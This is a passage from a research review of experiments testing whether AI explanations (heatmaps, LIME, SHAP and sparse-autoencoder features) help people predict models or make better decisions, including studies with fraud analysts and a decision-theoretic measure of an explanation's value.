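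CRAFT's success with huskies was not repeated in a later experiment. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested its own rival method with 465 participants, using the same kind of test but adapted sets of photographs. CRAFT's utility for huskies and wolves was 0.89, worse than no explanation, while *VisionLogic*'s method reached 1.25. For foxes, again no method beat having no explanation. But people without explanations already predicted 86 per cent of the outputs on foxes, against 60 per cent in the earlier study, so the two tests can't have been equally hard. A method's utility score therefore applies to a particular set of photographs and may change a lot with a different set.

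### Explanations that are wrong by a known amount

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, changing only the correctness of an explanation and keeping its appearance the same. Their 200 online participants saw curves instead of photographs, so they could not rely on what they knew about animals or plants.

Each curve moved up and down at random over 200 time points. The researchers added a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B), 30 time points wide, somewhere in each curve. The random movement produced bumps of a similar size, so the added feature was hard to find by eye. A heatmap marked where the feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. The researchers set each "AI classification" themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly what a correct explanation would highlight.

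One group saw heatmaps in the right place. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the feature. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves, learning the answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

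| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Named peaks or valleys |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100 per cent. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive because the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 70 and 55 per cent, and could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more.

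They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent. The figures also fit a simpler account, in which accuracy falls steadily until it nears chance. Accuracy fell by an estimated 7 points or so from 100 to 85 per cent, and by about 8 from 85 to 70. At 70 per cent, people were only 4 points above chance, so their accuracy could not fall much further. An easier task, with more room between a perfect score and chance, could distinguish the two accounts.

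Many people predicted poorly even with the correct heatmaps. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the last 20 curves correctly, a score that guessing would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. Many of the others stayed near 50 per cent. Only 12 of the 23 could name the rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Others may have learned a useful habit, such as associating certain shapes under the highlight with Class A, without working out the rule.

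Participants' ratings of their own understanding reflected this poorly. At 55 per cent correctness, hardly anyone could predict the AI, but 37 per cent still agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59 per cent of those who saw correct heatmaps. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, and hardly at all in most other cases.

Every group in this experiment had a heatmap, so it can't measure a simulatability gain. We don't know whether the shifted heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the peak or valley. The experiment measured correctness as overlap with a known region, and a deletion score may not track that overlap. It therefore shows that correctness can matter to people, but not that existing faithfulness scores measure that kind of correctness.

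### A correct explanation can teach nothing

An explanation conveys knowledge of a model only if it reflects what determines the model's output and somebody learns from it. A computed score is an imperfect test of whether the explanation reflects the model. A simulation test also depends on whether people learn from the explanation, so a poor result can come from either an unfaithful explanation or a faithful one that people can't use. Researchers need both measurements to tell which.

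Participants also had different tasks in the two experiments. Colin and colleagues' participants saw no heatmaps during the test, although Baer and colleagues describe them as predicting from the explanations alone. They had to extract a general rule and apply it to new photographs. Baer and colleagues' participants had a heatmap on every test curve and needed to know only what to look for in the highlighted area. More than half of them still gave fewer than 16 correct answers, which is more discouraging given this help.

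Baer and colleagues cite the nutrition experiments and accept that success in such a test may not lead to better decisions, but they defend simulation as a minimal requirement. They argue that if explanations can't help people predict an AI in a controlled task, where prior knowledge neither helps nor interferes, they are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On this view, passing the test only justifies testing an explanation method further.

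The defence works best for explanations meant to help by teaching people how a model behaves. An explanation can also help by pointing to something people can judge for themselves. A radiologist might look at a heatmap, notice a shadow she had overlooked and make the right diagnosis, without getting any better at predicting the classifier's output on the next scan. Baer and colleagues deliberately removed that kind of expertise from their task, so a heatmap that failed their test could still help her.

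## Text classification with AI help: what decision accuracy can show

If explanations can help people who still cannot predict a model, researchers may do better to measure decisions directly. A bank cares more about how well its loan officers decide than about whether they can predict the classifier. But decision accuracy depends on the task as well as the explanation. A good explanation may not improve accuracy if people already know what is in it, and a useless one may improve it by persuading people to copy an AI that is better at the task than they are.

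### Beer, books and logic questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all the earlier studies where explanations had improved decisions, the AI was better than the people it was helping. In the nutrition experiments, for example, even people with explanations would have done slightly better by copying the AI every time. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

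They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 multiple-choice logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions right. In pilot tests, people without help scored 87 per cent on beer reviews, 85 on book reviews and 67 on logic questions. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

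There were about 100 people in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation:

- Top answer: the display highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer.
- Both answers: it also highlighted words that counted towards the opposite answer.
- Adaptive: it highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent.

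LIME chose the words, except in one adaptive condition where a researcher picked convincing phrases by hand. For the logic questions, the researchers found no automatic method that gave reasonable explanations, so they shortened the preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote their own supporting arguments for the wrong ones.

People with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but none of the explanations raised accuracy significantly above what people achieved with just the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent without help, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights for the top answer.

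Explanations had little to add once participants could see the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who copied the AI on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, at the unaided average of 82 per cent, would get 44 or 45 of the 50 right, or about 89 per cent. The group that saw confidence without explanations had the same accuracy. Those participants may not have used this strategy, and the reviews that made the AI unsure may also have been harder for people, but the calculation shows how much confidence figures alone can help.

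Overall scores were similar, but on beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's top answer did better than the confidence group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

The book reviews don't fit this conclusion, because explaining the top answer improved accuracy on them by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. The reviews that the AI got wrong were easy for most people working alone, so participants may have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of book participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of logic participants. All these comparisons also rest on very few AI mistakes, only 8 in each set of reviews and 7 in the logic questions,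 and recruiting more participants would not have changed that.

The logic result is also limited because the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, so the explanations had no connection to how the AI reached its answers. The experiment shows that people accept wrong answers more often when someone has written a good argument for those answers, but it provides little evidence about explanations derived from a model.

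Participants' opinions of the AI's help were again a poor guide to their accuracy. On the logic questions, 63 per cent of people who saw adaptive explanations rated the help as useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

Later studies of explanations in ordinary language found similar patterns. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People relied on the AI more, but their reliance on its wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on its right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice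 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

### Deceptive hotel reviews

Explanations raised accuracy much more in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had made up the deceptive ones. People are very bad at this task, but a simple classifier that adds up word weights was right 87 per cent of the time.

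Eighty people in each condition judged 20 reviews each:

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| Answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Answer and heatmap of the ten weightiest words | 72.5% |
| Answer and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Classifier alone* | *87%* |

The heatmap added more than 10 points to the classifier's answer. However, people could have achieved most of this simply by following the classifier more often. They followed its answer 78.7 per cent of the time with a heatmap. If $a$ is the share of right answers they followed and $b$ the share of wrong ones, the two averages give

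$$0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787, \qquad 0.87a + 0.13(1-b) = 0.725.$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.79$ and $b \approx 0.74$, so people followed the classifier's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between the two rates with real heatmaps. Someone who followed 78.7 per cent of the answers at random would be right about 71 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the participants.

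Lai and Tan also showed some people heatmaps that highlighted random words. These people followed the classifier 73.4 per cent of the time, significantly more than those who saw its answer without a heatmap. Real heatmaps raised the rate further, so the choice of words mattered somewhat. But people also followed the classifier more when Lai and Tan falsely told them that it was only 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than guessing.

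### The best score anyone could achieve

It is hard to judge a gain of 10 points, or of none, without knowing how large it could have been. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to estimate this. They describe a decision task in four parts, which for a loan officer would be:

- The state is the fact she doesn't know, such as whether the applicant will repay.
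- The signal is the information she has, such as the application, the classifier's output and the explanation.
- The action is what she chooses, here to approve or reject.
- The payoff is the score for each combination of action and state.

They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each state occurs with each signal, and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. With a signal $V$, her average score is

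$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid V = v\right]\right],$$

where $u(a,s)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody with the same signal can do better on average.

This ideal person's best attainable score is the same with and without the explanation. An explanation method computes its result from the input and the model's output, so if she has both and reasons perfectly, she learns nothing new from it. If she has the model's full input, she doesn't need its output either. Explanations can help real people only because they miss things or reason imperfectly.

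To estimate how much real people could gain, Guo and colleagues first collect their decisions without explanations, $A^H$. They give these decisions to the ideal decision-maker in place of the full input $X$, and calculate two differences:

$$\text{room for improvement} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

$$\text{value of the explanation itself} = R_{A^H \cup Z} - R_{A^H}$$

Here $Z$ is the explanation. The second difference is how much it adds to the information already in people's decisions.

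Suppose 100 people apply for loans. Fifty have low debt, and 40 of them will repay. The other 50 have high debt, and 15 of them will repay. Nothing else in the application is related to repayment. An officer gets one point for approving somebody who repays or rejecting somebody who doesn't. Approving everyone would score 55. Approving only people with low debt would score 40 + 35 = 75, which is the maximum. The classifier rejects everyone with high debt, and its explanation states whether the applicant's debt is high or low.

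| | Officer who goes by debt | Officer who approves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Score without an explanation | 75 | 55 |
| Best score from her decisions plus the explanation | 75 | 75 |
| Best score from the full application | 75 | 75 |

The first officer can't gain anything from the explanation, while the second could gain 20 points. An experiment with a thousand officers who already decide like the first would find no effect, even though the explanation is perfectly faithful and anyone who read a few examples could predict every one of the classifier's outputs.

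Now suppose the explanation only highlights the line where the debt is printed, without stating whether the debt is high or low. The highlight is the same on every application, so it has no value by itself, even for the second officer. But she might look at the line, realise what she has been missing and reach 75. Ruling out any gain therefore requires showing both that the explanation has no value by itself and that people could not improve by making better use of the rest of the input.

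Even then, the measure can miss a possible gain, because it assumes that people make good use of what they know. An officer who mistakenly approves only applicants with high debt would score 25. Her decisions perfectly indicate each applicant's debt, so the formula gives her a score of 75 and shows no room for improvement, although pointing out her mistake could help her a great deal.

### What was there to gain from the review explanations?

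Guo and colleagues applied these measures to both review experiments. In the deception study, the decisions people made with only the classifier's answer captured about a fifth of the value available in the reviews, so they could improve a lot. The heatmaps and similar reviews themselves supplied roughly 26 to 39 per cent of the missing value. Accuracy rose by 10 points with heatmaps, 8 with similar reviews and 7 with random heatmaps, all statistically reliable gains.

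Random heatmaps also raised decision accuracy, so a gain need not come from knowledge of the model. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gain were 7 to 13 points with real heatmaps and 3 to 10 points with random ones, so they overlap.

Of the explanations in the sentiment study, only the top-answer highlights for book reviews contained information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues write that their method would have predicted this result before the experiment.

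A null result on a decision task may reflect the task rather than the explanation. People who can already tell whether a beer review is positive have little use for highlighted adjectives, but the highlights might help someone who reads the language poorly. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, so that researchers can choose explanations that add to what people already know.

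Their account of the sentiment study is incomplete, however. Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose unambiguous reviews, so a perfectly careful reader could probably have scored well above 89 per cent. Highlights could have helped by pointing people to a sentence they had overlooked, such as a negative ending after a cheerful start, just as the highlighted debt line could help the second officer. They may have failed to help because they were poor highlights, or because people largely ignored them, as the researchers suspected in the nutrition experiments.

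The estimates are uncertain too. Almost every review is unique, so an ideal decision-maker with the full data could memorise the right answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar reviews, but the results depend on the grouping. They acknowledge that the ideal score is a strict upper limit only if participants see the grouped information, but participants in both experiments read the full reviews. They also had to recreate the explanations for the deception study because the published data did not include them.

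### Auditing a model

The same method works when the decision is about the model itself. Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. For each prompt, the decision-maker saw text produced by one of the models and judged whether that model was the one trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many distinct patterns, called features. Each explanation described in words one to five of the most important features.

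Most of the useful information was in the first three features. Accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 points with three, 3 with four and 4 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the decision-maker left much of the available information unused, and suggest training as a remedy. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that without such a benchmark, researchers can't tell whether a weak result means that the technique failed or that the task was too easy or too hard.

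However, the decisions in this test all came from a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than from people. The model was also instructed to act as a security analyst only in the version with features, which may have affected its answers. The demonstration shows how researchers could use the method in an audit, but it is weak evidence that such explanations would help a human auditor.

### The right answer, the model's answer and the model's mistakes

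Chen and colleagues give another reason why explanations help with some tasks and not others. They distinguish between knowing the right answer, knowing the model's answer and knowing when the model is wrong. A loan officer might know that an applicant will repay, that the classifier will reject him, or that the classifier is wrong about him. Simulation tests measure whether people know the model's answer, and decision tests measure whether they know the right one. Once the officer has seen a yes-or-no output, knowing whether it is wrong amounts to knowing the right answer.

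Chen and colleagues argue that an explanation derived only from the model can help people predict the model's answers, but can't by itself help them recognise its mistakes. They imagine an alien who understands no human language and sees the word "basketball" highlighted in articles that a classifier labels as sport. The alien can learn to predict that other articles containing these symbols will get the same label. But it doesn't know what sport is, so it can't tell when the label is wrong and can do no better than accept every answer.

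To recognise mistakes, people need what Chen and colleagues call intuitions about the task, which include knowledge and beliefs. These may concern which features are relevant, as when a loan officer distrusts a rejection because it depends on the applicant's name, or the direction of a feature's effect, as when she notices that the classifier counted a higher income against the applicant. An explanation lets her compare the classifier's decision with her own view of how lending works, but it helps only as far as that view is correct.

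Few people have useful intuitions about deceptive reviews. The classifier treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of deception, partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who doesn't know this may dismiss the highlighted word as irrelevant and overrule a correct answer. She could also learn something about deception from it, but probably only if somebody explained why the word matters.

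Chen and colleagues tested the role of intuitions with 242 people, who judged from age and education whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles with a simulated AI's prediction and a note of which fact influenced it more. For one group, they replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with the AI 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for people who saw the real names. The 54.3 per cent figure largely reflects the design. Half the predictions contradicted what most people would expect, so anyone who ignored the AI and followed those expectations would have agreed with it half the time.

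A narrower comparison gives better evidence about explanations. It covers the 70 people who believed that education and age both raise income and that education matters more. When the AI made the prediction they would expect, agreement was 90.7 per cent if it highlighted education and 83.6 per cent if it highlighted age. Only the explanation differed, so people were judging it against their own beliefs. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly test their theorems.

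Their argument needs one qualification, because the alien could use the AI's confidence to learn where mistakes were more common without understanding the reviews. Bansal and colleagues' AI classified 96 per cent of the beer reviews correctly when its confidence was high and 72 per cent when it was low. The alien should still accept every answer, because 72 per cent is better than a guess. But the researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence using reviews whose correct labels they knew, so these figures contained information about its mistakes that did not come from the model alone. Chen and colleagues recommend including this kind of information in explanations, for example by stating how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word.

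Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) sets a stricter standard. It argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any explanation method. Guo and colleagues reject this as a general rule. A warning that a classifier is often wrong about self-employed applicants doesn't verify any single answer, but it could prompt a loan officer to review what she knows about an applicant's business before deciding.

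## Fraud analysts: explanations tested on professional work

Most participants so far were crowd workers or students doing tasks that researchers had set up. Fraud analysts decide every day whether to let real payments through, and three studies tested explanations on this kind of work. Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, worked on all three. None found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions compared with the model's risk score alone.

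### Payments the model was unsure about

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied an online retailer whose model gives each payment a risk score. Analysts review the payments with middling scores, checking details such as the shipping address, the billing email and the time since the last transaction, then accept or decline each payment.

Three professional analysts, all experienced users of the system, reviewed 200 past payments with the data alone, then 200 with the data and the score, and finally 900 with the data, the score and an explanation. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees) each supplied 300 of the explanations. Each explanation listed the six facts that had contributed most to the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The researchers knew which payments had turned out to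 be fraudulent, and chose the sample so that about half were.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
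| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

With the score, analysts decided about 15 seconds faster, but their accuracy fell to roughly chance. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score may have helped little because the model was uncertain about all of these payments. The fall in accuracy was significant only at their lenient threshold of .10 (p = .08). Analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so some of the gain in speed may have come from practice.

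The samples also differed in their share of frauds. The rates in the table imply that 46 per cent of the payments in the data-only condition were fraudulent, against 53 per cent of those shown with a score. Analysts accepted most payments, so a sample with more frauds led to more mistakes. If both conditions had contained equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, accuracy would have been about 60 per cent with data only and 53 per cent with a score, a gap of 7 points instead of 11.

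Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of 5 to 9 points.

Analysts also rated each explanation, and they rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster. They did take longest with LIME, so in this case the ratings agreed with behaviour. Jesus and colleagues suspect that LIME was unpopular because it was repetitive. Across all its explanations, LIME used only 34 of the 111 available facts, and one fact appeared in 90 per cent of the explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107. When LIME and TreeInterpreter explained the same score, they had fewer than two of their six facts in common on average.

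### Making the test more like the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, a 2022 preprint published in 2024, ran the experiment again with the same retailer, analysts and explanation methods, but on new payments. They removed several simplifications:

- Fraud made up 15 per cent of the payments, its real rate in this work, instead of about half.
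- They counted the cost of each mistake in dollars, where the earlier study had treated all mistakes as equal.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their real job.
- Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.
- Two extra conditions had useless explanations. One listed random facts about the payment, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on its timestamp.
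- Analysts answered the same questions about their confidence in every condition, and gave interviews at the end.

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it works out as

$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\sum_{i \in D} v_i + 3\sum_{i \in F} v_i}{4\sum_{i \in L} v_i},$$

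where $v_i$ is the value of payment $i$, $D$ is the set of legitimate payments the analyst declined, $F$ is the set of frauds the analyst accepted, and $L$ is the set of all legitimate payments.

They assumed that a customer who makes a legitimate payment of $100 will bring in another $300 later, so accepting the payment is worth $400. Declining it loses $80 on average, because there is a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing the later business. Accepting a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, nearly four times as much, because the retailer has to refund the real owner of the card, loses the goods and may attract more fraud.

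| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Passed to a senior | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| ... and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| ... and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| ... and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
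| ... and random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| ... and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy by nearly 6 points (p = .03), but regret hardly changed. Analysts who saw the score declined fewer legitimate payments, which saved the retailer little money, and they caught no more fraud. Accuracy is a poor measure here because accepting every payment would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, without stopping any fraud. Analysts had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret with LIME, though neither differed significantly from the result with the score alone.

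The score also made analysts 28 seconds faster on average. About 22 of those seconds came from a drop in the share of payments passed to a senior colleague, from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent, because the researchers added 600 seconds for each of those payments.

Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or the share of payments passed on, compared with the score alone. Analysts took about 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter, and both delays were statistically significant. Regret was much the same with random and irrelevant facts as with the real explanations.

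Analysts' ratings, however, did depend on what the explanations contained. Analysts were sure of their decisions more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by over 10 percentage points. With random or irrelevant facts, they were less confident than with real explanations, and they rated the quality of their information lower than when they had no explanation, even though the data and score were the same. So they could tell a sensible list of facts from a useless one, but they made no better decisions with the sensible lists.

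The order of the conditions makes the comparison less certain. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the two useless kinds last. By then they may have learned to skip unhelpful explanations, which might partly explain why SHAP slowed them down the most.

### How much did the conclusion change?

Jesus and colleagues' 2021 study and the later experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues both found that adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless call their conclusion drastically different, and describe the 2021 study as having attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. The results do differ on two other points. The score lowered accuracy in 2021 but raised it in the later experiment, and explanations slowed analysts significantly only in the later one.

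The artificial share of fraud affected the 2021 results. If fraud had made up 15 per cent of the payments and the analysts had made each kind of error at the same rate as in the study, their accuracy would have been about 77 per cent with data only, 72 per cent with the score, and 78 to 81 per cent with the three explanation methods. Analysts with data only were the most accurate in the published results, but they would have been less accurate than analysts with any of the explanation methods.

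But the score would still have looked harmful, so this can't fully explain the change. Analysts may use a score differently when fraud is rare or when they can pass on a difficult payment. The analysts also had more practice with explanations by the later experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once, so we can't tell which one mattered, or whether the 2021 result was partly chance.

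Making the sample realistic also made the test less sensitive. With a fraud rate of 15 per cent, 500 payments contain about 75 frauds, half as many as analysts saw with each explanation method in 2021. With so few frauds, even a 15-point difference in the share caught might not be statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that two of the methods slowed analysts down, but weaker evidence that explanations have no effect on how much fraud analysts catch.

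### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Both experiments treated SHAP as a single method, but its values can be calculated in several ways. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai.

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to the output, taken over every order in which the features could be added. For feature $i$ out of $d$ features, it is

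$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi \text{ and } i) - v(B_\pi)\Big),$$

where $\pi$ runs through all $d!$ possible orders, $B_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the brackets.

Suppose a payment is large and comes from a new card. The expected risk is 0.10 if we know neither fact, 0.30 if we know only the amount, 0.20 if we know only that the card is new, and 0.60 if we know both. The amount adds 0.20 if we learn it first and 0.40 if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. The new card's value is 0.20. The two values add up to the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

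Most models can't run with a feature missing, so we have to put something in its place. We could set the unknown amount to zero, to the average amount, or to amounts from randomly chosen payments. We could also take amounts only from payments that resemble this one in other ways, or from payments that the model scored differently. Each choice gives different values of $v$, and therefore a different explanation of the same output.

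Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared the eight formulations with a no-explanation condition in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts. One of the five datasets contained real card payments, while the others concerned maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, along with short sentences based on them. They judged whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

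No formulation reliably improved accuracy. Compared with no explanation, the odds ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no difference. None was statistically significant, though moderate effects remain possible. The odds ratio was 1.02 for the counterfactual formulation, which compares a case with altered versions that the model scores differently. If people were right 75 per cent of the time without an explanation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their accuracy with a counterfactual explanation would run from about 68 to 82 per cent.

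Three of the eight formulations clearly raised confidence. The odds ratios were 1.49 when the average replaced the missing feature, 1.58 when values from similar cases replaced it, and 1.55 for the counterfactual formulation. Any of the three would raise an even chance of reporting strong confidence to about 60 per cent. A fourth formulation was borderline at 1.30, and the other four had no clear effect, so the paper's statement that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too broad.

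Two of these three formulations were also the least accurate by their own definitions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a network to estimate each formulation's Shapley values, so that it could produce explanations in milliseconds. The estimates picked the correct top feature only 53 per cent of the time for the counterfactual formulation and 63 per cent for the one based on similar cases. For the other six, they picked it at least 80 per cent of the time, including 90 per cent for one of them. People therefore became more confident with explanations that often put the wrong feature first.

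Participants most often found explanations clear when each missing feature took values drawn independently from the rest of the data, but this formulation had no significant effect on their confidence. They more often found explanations confusing when the Shapley values were concentrated on a few features. These sparse explanations also went with lower confidence, although researchers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

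### Did the computed scores fail to predict usefulness?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether sparsity, deletion scores and similar computed measures predicted participants' ratings of clarity and confidence. They found no positive relation, and concluded that these measures are "decoupled" from clarity and from usefulness for decisions.

This supports the part of the claim about clarity. It is much weaker evidence about usefulness, because the researchers did not test whether the scores predicted accuracy. Such a test would probably have found little, since accuracy barely varied between formulations. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, because the paper itself describes explanations that raise confidence without improving accuracy as a danger. A computed score that fails to predict confidence may therefore be no worse as a measure of usefulness. A better test would need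 explanations that differ in how much they help, as the heatmaps of huskies and wolves did.

The researchers also warn of automation bias, a form of overreliance. They infer the risk from higher confidence and unchanged accuracy. Higher confidence is a reason to check for the bias, but they did not measure it directly or report how often people accepted wrong scores with and without explanations.

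### Are tests on professional work worth the cost?

The main argument for these tests is that they measure what the user of a system cares about. A retailer wants to lose less money and review payments faster, and it could learn little about either from the analysts' confidence. A test on the real job also includes pressures that a simpler task would leave out, such as the cost of passing a payment to a senior colleague.

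Many evaluations with professionals still collect only ratings. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) had 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rate two kinds of explanation. They rated the paper's own kind higher, and the paper took this as confirmation that it was ready for use in audits. Ratings like these may show which explanation professionals prefer without showing whether it improves their decisions. The fraud analysts felt more confident with real explanations, but they did not make better decisions.

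Even a trial with professionals and a real task needs a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which five anaesthetists tried to detect the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's prediction and SHAP explanations than with no help, but nobody saw the prediction alone, so it could have produced the whole improvement.

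Testing explanations on professional work takes considerable effort. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that the fraud analysts had to take time from their daily work to participate. Only three analysts were available for this retailer, so the researchers could randomly assign payments to conditions, but not people. One proposal is to screen explanation methods with simulated analysts first, as in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023). Another way to save effort is to develop experimental designs that other researchers can reuse, the subject of a 2025 seminar that Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on in *Explainability in Focus*.

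It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. Chen and Talwalkar conclude from the fraud study and one other that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". The other study used a stand-in for matching papers to peer reviewers, and people made worse decisions with popular explanation methods. But these are only two tasks, and the fraud analysts could see all the data and reviewed only payments that were difficult for the model. Explanations might add more where people can't inspect everything themselves.

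Professionals may use an AI differently in other jobs. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), analysts who judge whether the same person committed several crimes often checked an AI's suggestions against their traditional methods. A fraud analyst with about a minute for each payment has less time for this. The fraud analysts received no feedback during the experiment, and said in interviews that learning from feedback was an important part of their real work. They asked for explanations that showed how the listed facts related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to direct them to the relevant data. Neither experiment with the retailer's analysts tested these features.

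## Programs and language models in place of human participants

The retailer in the fraud experiments could spare only three analysts, who reviewed a few hundred payments with each kind of explanation. Since 2020, researchers have tried to avoid such limits by using simulators, programs or language models that replace the person predicting the task model's output. A simulator can work through thousands of cases and dozens of explanation methods. Its score shows whether an explanation contains information the simulator can use, but people may not use the same information.

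### Correcting for explanations that give away the answer

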